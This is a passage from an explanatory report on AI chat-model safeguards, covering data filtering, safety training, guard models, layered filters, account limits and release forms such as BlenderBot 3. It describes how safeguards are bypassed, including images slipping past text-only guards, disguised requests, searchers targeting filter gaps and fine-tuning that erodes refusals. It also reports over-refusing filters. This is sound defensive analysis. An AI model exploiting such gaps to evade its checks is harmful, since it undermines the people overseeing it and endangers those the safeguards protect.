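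The KeLing apps made pictures and videos, so they are only indirect evidence about chat models, but they show that a determined deployer can present a harmful tool as a harmless product and get it into a major app store. *Dangerous by Design*, a report by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, is closer to image-based chat. It found that some apps could turn pictures of real people into sexually explicit chatbots. Such an app harms the person in the picture even if it does exactly what the user wants.

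### Deployers who choose the wrong setting

A careless deployer can cause harm with a model that would be acceptable in another setting. Dinan and colleagues give the example of Alana, a research chatbot that read out a newspaper article and announced that Santa Claus was "definitely dead". A small child might be heartbroken to hear this, even though an adult would laugh. No ordinary safety classifier would flag the sentence, because the harm depends on who hears it.

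Their other example, which is far more serious, comes from a study of voice assistants. A participant told Apple's Siri that he was taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks he could have that night. Siri replied that it had set an alarm for 10 p.m., and he concluded that he could drink until 10. The researchers classed the potential harm as death, since combining opioids and alcohol can stop a person's breathing.

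Both systems were older than Multi-Modal BlenderBot, and neither was discussing an image. A modern model would probably understand the question about painkillers. But the same misunderstanding could arise if someone photographed a pill bottle and the model misread the label, and a filter for offensive language would not catch the mistake.

Dinan and colleagues also cite research in which people treated chatbots as a different kind of partner from a website or an ordinary computer program. They expect some users to bring emergencies to a chatbot for that reason. A company that deploys a friendly model to chat about holiday photos may therefore find that some users confide in the model about suicide. Deployers need to prepare for what users are likely to do, even if the product wasn't designed for it.

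It can be hard to tell carelessness from intent. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports on a working paper from Cornell and Georgetown universities about apps that replace one face with another. The researchers tested 155 of these apps by hand and found that 109 (70%) could be used to make fake nudes of people without their consent. Another 16 blocked only some attempts. The unsafe apps had almost 60 million downloads on Google Play. The tests are good evidence of what the apps allow, but they do not show how often users abuse them.

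Some of the developers may not have considered the danger, and a warning in a model card might help them. But Indicator also reports that many advertised on pornographic websites while describing their apps innocently in the stores. Those developers plainly knew what some customers wanted, and a warning would not deter them.

### Deployers who save on safeguards

A safety classifier has to process every message, which adds computing costs and may delay the reply. It can also interrupt harmless conversations. If each harmless reply has an independent 4% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 25% of harmless seven-reply conversations (1 − 0.96⁷) will be interrupted at least once. If these delays and interruptions drive customers away, the deployer has a reason to make the classifier less strict or turn it off.

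The deployer bears these costs, but the harm often falls on someone else. A woman whose photo is altered is usually not a customer, so she can't punish the company by taking her business elsewhere. In an ordinary chat service, the person harmed is more often the user, which gives the company more reason to care. But a user who gets confident, wrong advice may discover the mistake too late or not at all.

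Companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend or romantic partner, may be an example of this kind of saving. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* describes a working paper from the University of Washington and Georgetown about almost 500 such apps. It warns that many of them do too little to stop users from copying a real person without consent. Grace Brigham, one of the researchers, said the apps seemed to rely mainly on reports from the people affected. Waiting for complaints is probably cheaper than checking each new character, but people can't report copies of themselves that they don't know about.

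This evidence concerns chat models directly, but it covers protection for third parties, not insults or bad advice to users. It doesn't prove that the companies left out safeguards to save money, and neither does the evidence from Hugging Face Spaces. Many people who build Spaces earn nothing from them and may never have thought about filters, and a reader can't tell from the code why a filter is missing.

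### How fine-tuning can undo safety training

Safety training works by changing a model's weights, and fine-tuning changes them again. Suppose a furniture shop takes a multimodal chat model that declines dangerous requests and fine-tunes it on 10,000 friendly conversations about customers' living rooms. Because the model helps in every example, it may become more willing to help with everything, including requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. The shop might not notice, because it would test the model only on questions about furniture.

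How much safety a model loses depends on the model, the data and the length of the training. Dinan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small, carefully chosen dataset made a language model less toxic, so a small dataset could plausibly make a model less safe too. Someone who wants unsafe output can choose the data for that purpose, as Zhang apparently did.

Multi-Modal BlenderBot has little refusal training for fine-tuning to erase, but fine-tuning could weaken its control strings. If a deployer fine-tuned it on new dialogues without any strings, the model might gradually lose the link between "positive/neutral" and pleasant replies. Removing offensive material before the original training would be harder for a deployer to undo by accident, but it would not be enough on its own. Dinan and colleagues describe chatbots trained on clean data that still sometimes responded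 to abuse aggressively, or in a way that people could take as flirting.

A developer's published failure rate applies only to the weights and settings the developer tested. A deployer who fine-tunes the model needs to test it again, including with the dangerous requests that customers are not supposed to make.

Altered models are easy to share. Hugging Face hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that some models on the site were designed specifically to undress people, but they do not estimate how many. An exact count would show how many are available but not how much harm they do, which depends partly on how often each is downloaded.

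### Old models are often good enough

Zhang began selling his software in August 2023, so the image models of that time were already good enough for paying customers. The price had nearly tripled by 2025, possibly because later versions were better, though Global Times does not explain the increase. The first apps in the KeLing network appeared in late 2025, about a year before Wired's investigation, so that business started without the models of 2026.

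A deployer who wants an insulting chatbot doesn't need a leading model. Multi-Modal BlenderBot could already produce insults in 2020. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so withholding a new model does little to prevent abuse that older public models already make possible.

With advice, the danger depends on how good the model is. An older model may be more dangerous to someone who trusts it, since it is more likely to misidentify a mushroom or a pill. But a newer, more competent model is more useful to someone who wants working instructions for a serious crime.

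## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and by how much?

A hosted service can apply several safeguards one after another. The developer filters the training data and trains the model to avoid unsafe replies. The operator then checks what each user sends and what the model produces, and restricts the accounts of people who misuse the service. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers an older image generator, listed refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers on requests and blocklists as separate measures. Google Cloud describes a similar combination for Gemini's images, in which the model may refuse a request or a filter may block the prompt or the response.

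Two figures describe how well a filter works. The catch rate is the share of unsafe inputs or replies that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. A filter that flags everything has a perfect catch rate, so both figures are needed to judge a filter.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can run a safety classifier over the training data and remove whatever it flags. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared this with other safeguards for text chatbots. The work came from the same Facebook lab as Multi-Modal BlenderBot, and Da Ju and Jason Weston worked on both.

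Researchers trained small chatbots on Reddit comments, then had each one reply to other Reddit comments. A safety classifier flagged 15.9% of the replies from the chatbot trained on unfiltered data. Removing every training example in which either the comment or the reply was offensive kept 70% of the data and lowered the rate to 5.8%. Removing everything by users who were often offensive kept 30% of the data but lowered the rate only to 11.1%, probably because many people who are usually civil are rude now and then. Neither kind of filtering made the chatbots worse at predicting what people had written.

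Xu and colleagues point out that if filtering removes all abuse from a chatbot's training data, the chatbot may not respond well to hostile users and may copy their language. Filtering only the small fine-tuning dataset is also not enough, because the model retains what it learned from the larger pre-training dataset.

Multimodal chat models pose a further problem, because pictures and text that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. A developer who filters the two separately would keep both a picture of a skunk and a compliment about someone's smell, even though together they make an insult. Removing harmful combinations requires a classifier that can recognize them, and the available ones often can't.

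Developers still filter training data, but they seldom publish how much it helps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions classifiers that reduce harmful material in the training data, including sexual content involving minors, but gives no figures for their effect.

### Safety training

Safety training teaches the model itself to respond differently to unsafe requests. Xu and colleagues tried an early version on the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. They replaced replies in the training data with a change of subject wherever a classifier had flagged the message or the original reply. In one example, someone writes "I hate everyone", and the model learns to suggest talking about Party City, a chain of party-supply shops.

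The training cut the share of flagged replies to Reddit comments from 10.0% to 0.9%, but the model changed the subject in 66% of its replies to those comments. In the filtering experiment, the researchers removed only about 30% of Reddit examples as offensive, so the model was probably avoiding many harmless comments too. In friendlier conversations, it changed the subject only 0.2% of the time.

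Xu and colleagues also had people judge replies in conversations where crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot. The training raised the share of safe replies from 55.0% to 75.6%. This cut the share of unsafe replies almost in half, but about one reply in four was still unsafe.

Without any filter, today's models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 plainly harmful requests as images to several open-weights models. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful replies to 6 of the requests and Pixtral-12B to 60. The models differ in more than their safety training, so that training may not explain the whole gap.

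OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) provides a closer comparison. It compares two modes of an image generator on the same 3,112 prompts, which the company designed to produce images that break its rules. In the ordinary mode, 22.0% of the images broke the rules, compared with 6.7% in the "thinking" mode. OpenAI attributes the lower rate to training that teaches the model to turn an unsafe request into a safe picture, such as a battle scene without the gore. But the thinking mode also reasons and uses tools before it makes an image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

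### Checks on text and image inputs

An input check examines the user's message before the model answers. It can be a blocklist, a small classifier or a guard model, which is a language model used as a safety classifier. Blocking a request at this stage saves the compute needed to generate a reply, but the check has to predict what the reply would contain. A request for a caption for a holiday photo looks harmless even if the model's reply would insult the people in it.

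The check must also receive everything the model receives. Zhang and colleagues tested three guard models on the same harmful requests, first as text and then as images.

| Guard model | What it can process | Blocked as text | Blocked as images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | Text and images | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

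The two text-only guards failed on images because they received only text. With Pixtral-12B, the guard that processes images reduced harmful replies from 60 to 2, while there were still 59 and 61 with the text-only guards.

A useless filter can look successful if the model behind it refuses on its own. With another model, InternVL3-8B, Zhang and colleagues counted 100 refusals in 100 requests with the multimodal guard and 91 with a text-only one. The multimodal guard produced 99 of its 100 refusals, but with the text-only guard, all 91 came from the model. Operators can easily tell the two kinds of refusal apart because a blocked request gets a fixed message that they wrote. If they count only total refusals, they may not discover that a filter does nothing until they switch to a less cautious model.

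Guard models that process both text and images often miss pairs of harmless-looking images and texts that are dangerous together. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as guards, including general-purpose models that they prompted to classify requests. On SIUO, the collection of such pairs, the guards caught an average of only 39%.

The table shows results for six of the models. "Ordinary questions" come from a general test of image understanding. "Suspicious wording" means a harmless picture paired with a harmless instruction phrased like a known attack.

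| Guard model | Caught on SIUO | False alarms, ordinary questions | False alarms, suspicious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1% | 25% |
| MultiGuard | 51% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 37% | 12% | 25% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Average of all 15 | 39% | 17% | 46% |

GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught the most dangerous combinations, but it also flagged one in five ordinary questions about pictures. He and colleagues likewise found that placing it in front of a chat model made the model much less helpful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model not trained specifically as a guard, caught almost as many dangerous combinations with far fewer false alarms. An operator may therefore do better with a capable general model than with a small specialized one, if the extra cost and delay are acceptable.

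Some guards flag inputs that contain nothing harmful. Wang and colleagues replaced the content of unsafe inputs with blank pictures, silence or filler words. MultiGuard still flagged 79% of the blanked image inputs, and the small general model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 99%. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B also flagged 93% of the ordinary questions about pictures, so its 69% catch rate on the SIUO cases came mostly from flagging nearly everything.

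Further training can make a guard model raise more false alarms. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard, it caught more unsafe inputs, and the share of SIUO cases it caught rose from 37% to 49%. But its false alarm rate on harmless pictures with suspicious wording rose from 25% to 47%.

Guards also raise many false alarms on other difficult tests. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) used 428 harmless pairs in which the image or the text might seem unsafe on its own, such as scenes from fiction. The paper's own guard flagged 42.5% of them, the lowest rate of any model compared, and Nemotron-Guard-3.5 flagged 78.3%. The test contains only tricky cases, so these guards would raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary holiday photos.

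### Checks on the finished reply

An output check examines the reply before the user receives it, so it can catch a bad answer to an innocent question. If a user shares a photo of their new haircut and the model calls it hideous, an input check can't catch the insult.

A very simple safeguard is to prevent the model from using any word on a blocklist. Xu and colleagues tested two blocklists on BlenderBot's replies to Reddit comments. A classifier flagged 10.0% of the replies without a blocklist and still flagged 9.1% and 7.9% with the two lists, because the model expressed the same insults in other words.

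A safety classifier worked much better. Xu and colleagues used one to check both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and if it flagged either, the chatbot changed the subject. The table compares the classifier with safety training. The middle column comes from 180 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, and the last column from ordinary chats.

| Version of BlenderBot | Safe replies when provoked | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
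|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 55.0% | None |
| Safety training only | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Dinan and colleagues' 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| Newer classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Classifier also trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

The classifier trained on provoked conversations left fewer unsafe replies and interrupted ordinary chats less often than the classifiers trained without them. It left about 10 unsafe replies in 180, compared with 81 for the chatbot without a safeguard. Adding the topic classifier reduced the number to about six, which could be due to chance, and raised the rate of interruptions from 0.3% to 4.8%.

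In tests by Xu and colleagues, a separate classifier was clearly safer than safety training. They still saw a reason to prefer safety training in the long run, because anyone who runs a published model can leave the classifier out.

The classifier's remaining mistakes often involved replies that are offensive only in context. For example, when a user asked whether the chatbot had a least favourite country, the classifier let through the chatbot's answer that it lived in the U.S. and hated it there.

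A stock reply can also be the wrong response. One version of the chatbot answered a boast about stealing from people in the park by changing the subject to Cheetos. That may be acceptable, but someone who mentions suicide needs help, and Xu and colleagues did not study how a chatbot should respond to that. The choice of stock reply matters even in ordinary conversation. Raters preferred the plain chatbot, 60% to 40%, to one trained to give a bland apology, but they had no clear preference when the safer version changed the subject instead.

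All of these results are for text. Newer guards can examine a reply together with the image that prompted it. The guard in *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) also examines the model's reasoning, which can contain unsafe material even when the final answer doesn't. On its own test set, the paper reports average F1 scores of 93.1 for this guard, 79.6 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 73.3 for the older Llama Guard 3 Vision. A guard usually does best on test data that resembles its training data, so GuardTrace-VL's advantage might be smaller on other test sets.

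### How much protection do the layers provide together?

OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 are unusually informative because they measure two safeguards, a prompt check and an image check, on the same unsafe images.

| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
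| Share caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe images missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The thinking mode produced far fewer unsafe images, but the share that would have reached users was almost the same. If the filters had still caught 96.1% of the unsafe images, those that got through would have made up only about 0.26% of all images (6.7% × 3.9%). The actual figure was more than three times as high, probably because the training eliminated mostly obvious cases, which the filters would have caught anyway, and left subtler ones.

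The two checks also tend to miss the same images. In the ordinary mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of the unsafe images and the image check missed 12.7%. If their mistakes were unrelated, 2.9% of the unsafe images (22.8% × 12.7%) would have passed both checks, but 3.9% did. The prompt check was still worthwhile because it caught 60 images that the image check missed. Even this modest overlap means a developer can't calculate a whole system's safety by multiplying figures from separate tests.

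These are OpenAI's own figures, and an AI grader decided which images were unsafe. The company also reused prompts in thinking mode to get enough unsafe images, so the 6,944 images are not independent trials.

In tests of the later Images 2.5, each layer's contribution varied with the kind of harm. The main version made a safe image for only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, and the filters blocked nearly all the rest, leaving 0.52% that produced an unsafe image. It made a safe image for 90.4% of the political prompts, so the filters had much less to block. The safeguards were weakest on requests related to wrongdoing, where 2.86% of prompts produced an unsafe image that the filters missed.

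Across all categories, the figure was 1.09% for Images 2.5 and 1.64% for Images 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Images 2.0 did better in the earlier test, at 0.87%, probably because the prompts were different. Neither system card gives a false-alarm rate, so it is unknown how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

### When searchers aim for the gaps

Suppose a model replies unsafely to 10% of inputs and a filter catches 90% of those replies. The failure rate falls to 1%, so someone trying inputs at random needs about 300 tries instead of 29 for a 95% chance of getting an unsafe reply. They would need fewer if they could tell what the filter misses.

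Suppose 1,000 people each send the model a photo, and 100 of the photos were taken at night. The model replies unsafely to 100 photos, including 10 of the night ones. The filter catches all 90 unsafe replies to daytime photos but none of the 10 to night photos, so its catch rate is 90%. Someone looking for unsafe replies who notices the pattern sends only night photos and gets an unsafe reply 10% of the time, as if there were no filter.

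Zhang and colleagues tested the WildGuard filter on 100 harmful requests. It blocked 98 when they were worded plainly, but only 28 to 30 when they were disguised. The models behind the filter refused another 34 to 44 of the disguised requests. A developer who reported only the result for plainly worded requests would greatly overstate the protection against a determined person.

Xu and colleagues' two best results, 94.4% and 96.6% safe replies, both come from tests on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke other versions of the chatbot. If those people had been able to practise against the two versions tested, they would probably have found more weaknesses.

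Some evidence suggests that people do learn in this way. During data collection, the odds that the chatbot would reply unsafely rose by about 15% with each message in a conversation, and by about 4% with each conversation a worker completed. Xu and colleagues believe that the workers were discovering each chatbot's weak points. The rise within a conversation could also occur because the chatbot is still responding to earlier hostile messages, but that doesn't explain why workers improved from one conversation to the next.

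### Account limits, monitoring and correction

Usage limits slow down people searching for a way past the filter, however much they know about it. If a model fails once in 10,000 random tries, the 30,000 or so tries needed against it would take 300 days at a limit of 100 messages a day. Someone with 50 accounts could make them in six days, so the limit's effect depends on how well the operator can stop people from opening many accounts.

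Suspending accounts can be more effective, because each caught attempt brings a user seeking unsafe replies closer to losing the account. Suppose a filter catches 95% of unsafe replies and the operator suspends an account after three catches. The chance that at least one unsafe reply gets through before the suspension is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Someone who wants a single embarrassing screenshot would therefore need about seven accounts on average. Collecting 1,000 unsafe replies would take about 6,300 accounts, since each account yields an average of 0.16 before its suspension.

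Automatically suspending users after three flags would also punish innocent people. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless chats, an ordinary user will reach three flags after an average of 150 chats, which could be a month of normal use. The operator therefore needs a person or a more accurate model to review the flags before suspending anyone. It also needs a way to find misuse that the filter misses, because someone who has found a gap in the filter can use it without triggering any flags.

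Reviewing conversations afterward can help with both problems. For biological risks, OpenAI uses advanced reasoning models and human reviewers to look for continuing misuse, and suspends some of the accounts involved. This review can take longer than a filter that runs while the user waits, but it comes too late to stop the first unsafe reply. OpenAI does not publish how much misuse it finds or how many accounts it suspends.

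The last safeguard is to correct failures once somebody finds them. An operator can block a particular input within minutes, but that doesn't help much if a slightly different one also works. Retraining the classifier on many reported failures takes longer but covers more variations.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests how much retraining can help. They collected 5,784 conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots and trained a new classifier on most of them. On similar conversations that were not in its training data, its F1 score was 80.8, compared with 60.7 for a classifier of the same size without this training. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, it scored 83.3, slightly below the other classifier's 84.8. Xu and colleagues published both the conversations and the new classifier, so other developers can use them.

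Correction depends on someone noticing and reporting the failure. People are more likely to notice an insult than bad advice, and the people who most want unsafe replies have no reason to report them. Much harm can also occur in the days before an operator acts, as it did in the Grok case.

### What filtering costs

Even a fairly accurate filter blocks many more harmless chats than unsafe ones when unsafe chats are rare. Suppose a service has a million chats, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are unsafe. A filter that catches 95% of the unsafe chats stops 950 and lets 50 through. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless chats, it blocks 19,980 of them, about 21 for every unsafe one it stops. Reviewing all 20,930 flagged chats at a minute each would take about 350 hours.

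A second filter can reduce missed chats or false alarms, depending on how the operator combines the two filters. The table assumes that both filters have the rates just given and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Unsafe chats missed | Harmless chats blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 50 | 19,980 |
| Block if either filter flags the chat | 2 or 3 | about 39,600 |
| Block only if both filters flag it | about 98 | about 400 |

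In practice, filters tend to make the same mistakes, as OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 suggest, so adding a second one usually helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. It is still sensible to block on a single flag when a missed chat could help someone make a weapon, and to require two when the worst outcome is a rude remark.

The false-alarm rate also depends on who is using the service. The classifier in ParlAI's catalogue that wrongly flagged about 16% of acceptable messages came from Xu and colleagues' project and was tested on hostile conversations. In ordinary chats, their chatbot with a classifier of this kind changed the subject only 0.3% of the time. An operator who relied on just one of these figures might reject a usable filter or be surprised by the number of false alarms during a heated argument.

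Some systems achieve good safety results mainly by refusing many requests. Zhang and colleagues found that the defence with the best safety results on Gemini models also refused most of the comparable harmless requests. Avoiding whole subjects also disrupts harmless conversations. Xu and colleagues' topic classifier steered BlenderBot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and relationships. Used alone, it interrupted 8.0% of ordinary replies, and raters preferred the chatbot without it by 63% to 37%. A chatbot with such a classifier might refuse to discuss a user's photo of his daughter's baptism.

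Safeguards burden some people more than others. In *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) describe a chatbot that talked with thousands of people a day and used a blocklist. They warn that a badly designed list can marginalize communities by blocking subjects people should be able to discuss. For example, a list might include the word "lesbian" because it often appears in searches for pornography. A woman who shared her wedding photo and used the word to describe herself would then get a refusal, while a straight couple with a similar photo would get congratulations.

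Classifiers can have the same fault even when they don't use a list. Xu and colleagues cite research by Maarten Sap and others, who found that widely used hate-speech datasets associate features of African American English with toxicity. A classifier trained on such data may mistake a friendly remark in that dialect for an insult, and it may also miss real insults. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only English-speaking annotators in the United States and counted a message as offensive when several agreed, so they may have overlooked remarks that offend mainly a minority.

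An average can hide this kind of unfairness. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats from nine-tenths of users and 11% of those from the remaining tenth, its overall false-alarm rate is 2%. To find the problem, the operator has to test the filter separately on harmless messages from different groups, including photos and dialects the original annotators rarely encountered.

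## Which form of release keeps the safeguards in place?

OpenAI could put two filters around its image generator because it runs the generator itself. A developer that gives its model to other people depends on them to keep such filters running, so the form of release determines which safeguards remain in place.

Developers have other options besides open weights and hosted services. In a paper-only release, the developer describes the model but keeps the weights. With weights on request, outsiders apply for a copy and the developer decides who gets one. With staged access, the developer starts with a few users or a small version of the model and widens access later. Open weights normally come with a licence, which may forbid some uses, and some developers also supply a separate filter.

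The table assumes that a searcher uses the least protected copy he can get.

| Form of release | What still hinders a searcher | What still hinders a malicious deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | He has no model to search unless someone rebuilds it | He must rebuild the model first |
| Weights on request | The developer's vetting, then only the safety training | The vetting and the terms he accepted, until someone leaks a copy |
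| Open weights under a licence | Only the safety training | Safety training, which he can weaken, and the risk of legal action |
| Open weights with a separate filter | Only the safety training, on a copy he runs himself | The same as with a licence alone, since he can leave the filter out |
| Hosted service | Safety training, filters, account limits, monitoring and corrections | All of these, and the operator can also cut him off |
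| Staged access | Whatever the current stage provides | Whatever the current stage provides |

A hosted service can keep every safeguard, even when other companies build apps on it, but the operator has to add them first. Grok was a hosted service, and its users got abusive images with plain requests.

A licence works best on companies with a reputation and money to lose, and does little to stop an anonymous operator with hundreds of apps. Some licences barely restrict use. The Apache 2.0 licence on the text-only BlenderBot, for example, does not forbid any particular use.

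Vetting fails if a single approved person passes the weights on. If each of 200 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. In 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers on request, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

A separate filter mainly helps careless deployers, and for them the default setting matters. ParlAI's sample commands for the text-only BlenderBot start a chat program that includes the safety layer, so a student who copies one gets the filter automatically.

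### BlenderBot 3 came out in three forms at once

BlenderBot 3 is a text chatbot that can search the internet and remember earlier conversations. In August 2022, Meta AI let anyone download the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. People had to apply for the version with 175 billion, which the company limited to academic researchers, organizations in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Adults in the United States could also chat with the model on a public website.

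Meta AI published weights so other researchers could check and build on the work without spending the energy to train another such model. It held back the largest version because it expected the potential for misuse to grow with size. Hardware was another barrier, since the 30B model needs 56 gigabytes of graphics memory and the 175B model needs 384.

On the website, a safety classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either check flagged something, the chatbot changed the subject. It gave prepared answers to messages about self-harm or medical matters such as covid. Users could mark a reply as rude or inappropriate, and the chatbot would apologize. A constant banner warned users that the model had faults.

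Meta AI had trained BlenderBot 2 itself to respond safely, but for BlenderBot 3 it relied mainly on the separate classifier, which had been safer in its earlier tests. This was a sensible choice for a website that the company ran, but it was less helpful for the downloadable versions.

The company also tested the models without these safeguards, using tests published by Dinan and colleagues. Each figure below is the share of replies that at least one of three automatic checks flagged as unsafe. The original tests use 180 messages of each kind.

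| Messages sent to the model | 3B model, open weights | 175B model, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly chat | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary Twitter posts | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| Offensive messages | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| Deliberate attempts to provoke the model | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The publicly downloadable model did worse on three of the four kinds of message, and the difference on the fourth could be due to chance. These results give no reason to withhold the larger model on grounds of rudeness, so the case for withholding it has to rest on what a more capable model could do for someone who misuses it.

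### What the public did with it

Within a few days of the launch, Meta AI had collected 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 replies as inappropriate, or fewer than 300. Still, Joelle Pineau, who managed the company's fundamental AI research, wrote that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses".

The real rate of inappropriate replies was probably much higher than the rate users reported. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Users had flagged about 0.1% of the chatbot's replies as inappropriate, but crowdworkers who checked a sample judged 1.1% to be inappropriate. Crowdworkers also rated as good 46% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate. An operator who relies on user reports alone will miss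 most failures and spend time on many replies that are fine.

The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the demo's classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, 60,128 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial.

| Messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Written by users | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Written by the chatbot | 0.59% | 2.4% |

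The chatbot was far more polite than the people talking to it, but it was about four times more likely to be inappropriate in the adversarial conversations than in the others. Part of this gap follows from the method, since the researchers sorted conversations by how many messages a classifier had flagged, using a 5% threshold that they acknowledge is fairly arbitrary.

The share of hostile users also depended on publicity. Before the launch, Meta AI had attracted a small audience with advertisements, and those users were much less hostile. After news reports and social media posts about the chatbot, many users wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook or its chief executive. A developer who tests a model only on a small, quiet audience may therefore underestimate how hostile users will be after a public release. Staged access gives better warning if the later stages also include people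 who are likely to misbehave.

### How the makers handled toxic users

The makers wanted to train the next version on these conversations, but hostile users could teach it to behave badly. A troll might give every insult a thumbs-up. Judging each message separately misses some of this, because one odd rating could be an honest mistake. A user who repeatedly gives odd ratings is easier to recognize.

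Meta AI reports an experiment with two kinds of people, "helpers" and "trolls". When half of them were trolls, ordinary training led to an error rate of 31%. Removing both suspicious examples and suspicious users cut it to 12%, compared with 8% if the researchers knew who the trolls were. When everyone was a helper, this filtering raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

Xu and colleagues trained the new version, BlenderBot 3x, to imitate good replies and avoid bad ones. They did not use a reply as a good example if the user had produced unsafe messages. In a test that used only safe conversations, crowdworkers judged 1.3% of the old model's replies inappropriate, compared with 0.4% of the new model's.

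They also retrained the safety classifier, which raised its F1 score on messages from the demo from 51 to 98. The old classifier had been running in the demo, so any unsafe reply that users received was one it had missed, which makes its score look worse than it would elsewhere. On an older set of messages written to fool a classifier, the new one scored 79 and the old one 86.

The researchers tried building more of the safety into the 3B model itself. They first taught it one stock sentence for sensitive moments, but it used that sentence far too often. They then varied the wording and added examples of conversations in which changing the subject would be wrong. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 64% to more than 99%, and the model still did well in ordinary chat. The researchers' own classifier judged the replies, so people might have found more faults.

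Safety training of this kind stays with the weights when someone downloads them, unless that person removes it by fine-tuning. The new classifier helped only people who used the demo. Xu and colleagues list the conversations and the crowdworkers' annotations as new releases. Someone with a 2022 copy of the model could use this data to improve it, but nobody could make them do so.

### Eight questions to ask before a release

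Meta AI followed an eight-step framework from Dinan and colleagues when it decided how to release BlenderBot 3. The framework's creators offer it as guidance and do not want it to block useful research except in extreme cases. Multi-Modal BlenderBot came out before the framework, but the steps are easy to apply to it.

1. Intended use. The researchers state what the model is for and consider what else people might do with it. Multi-Modal BlenderBot is for research on conversations about images, but someone could also turn it into a bot that comments on strangers' photos.
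2. Audience. They ask who will use the model, how many people that is, and how well those people understand its limits. Running the weights takes some technical knowledge, while anyone can use a website. But one programmer can put the weights behind a website, so the makers would have to plan for the general public in either case.
3. Envisioned impact. They list possible benefits and harms, and may even ask how a science-fiction author would turn the research into a dystopia. The warning by Shuster and colleagues about bad actors belongs here.
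4. Impact investigation. They measure how often the harms occur. The makers counted offensive replies to ordinary photographs, but they would also need to test awkward photographs, bad advice and deliberate provocation, with judges who can see the picture.
5. Wider viewpoints. They consult people outside the team. For this model, that could include people whose appearance strangers often mock.
6. Policies. They choose limits that fit the release. For weights, these could be a restrictive licence or release on request. For a demo, they could be a minimum age, a password, a cap on the number of users and the power to withdraw access.
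7. Transparency. They tell users what the model can and cannot do. A programmer needs a model card, which for this model should warn that the negative style string produces mostly offensive opening remarks. A visitor to a demo needs a short notice that he is talking to a machine and that it may be rude.
8. Feedback. They give people a way to report problems and use the reports to improve the model. Shuster and colleagues' project page now tells anyone who still needs the model to go back to an old version of ParlAI. No one is likely to repair a fault that somebody finds today.

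The framework does not turn the answers into a score, so two careful teams could make different decisions about the same model. For Multi-Modal BlenderBot, the answers seem to support offering a small demo to adults and sharing the weights on request, perhaps those of a version trained without the negative styles.

These limits have drawbacks. Dinan and colleagues warn that reading the requests could take a lot of work. A version without negative styles would be less useful to people who study offensive language. Withholding the tuned weights would have achieved little by itself, since others could rebuild the model.

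### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can't properly check a model they can't run. In 2020, Google cited safety as its reason for not offering a public demo of its chatbot Meena. It did not publish the model either, and Dinan and colleagues note that this made Google's experiments hard to reproduce. Much of what researchers know about rare failures and faulty filters comes from tests on models they could download.

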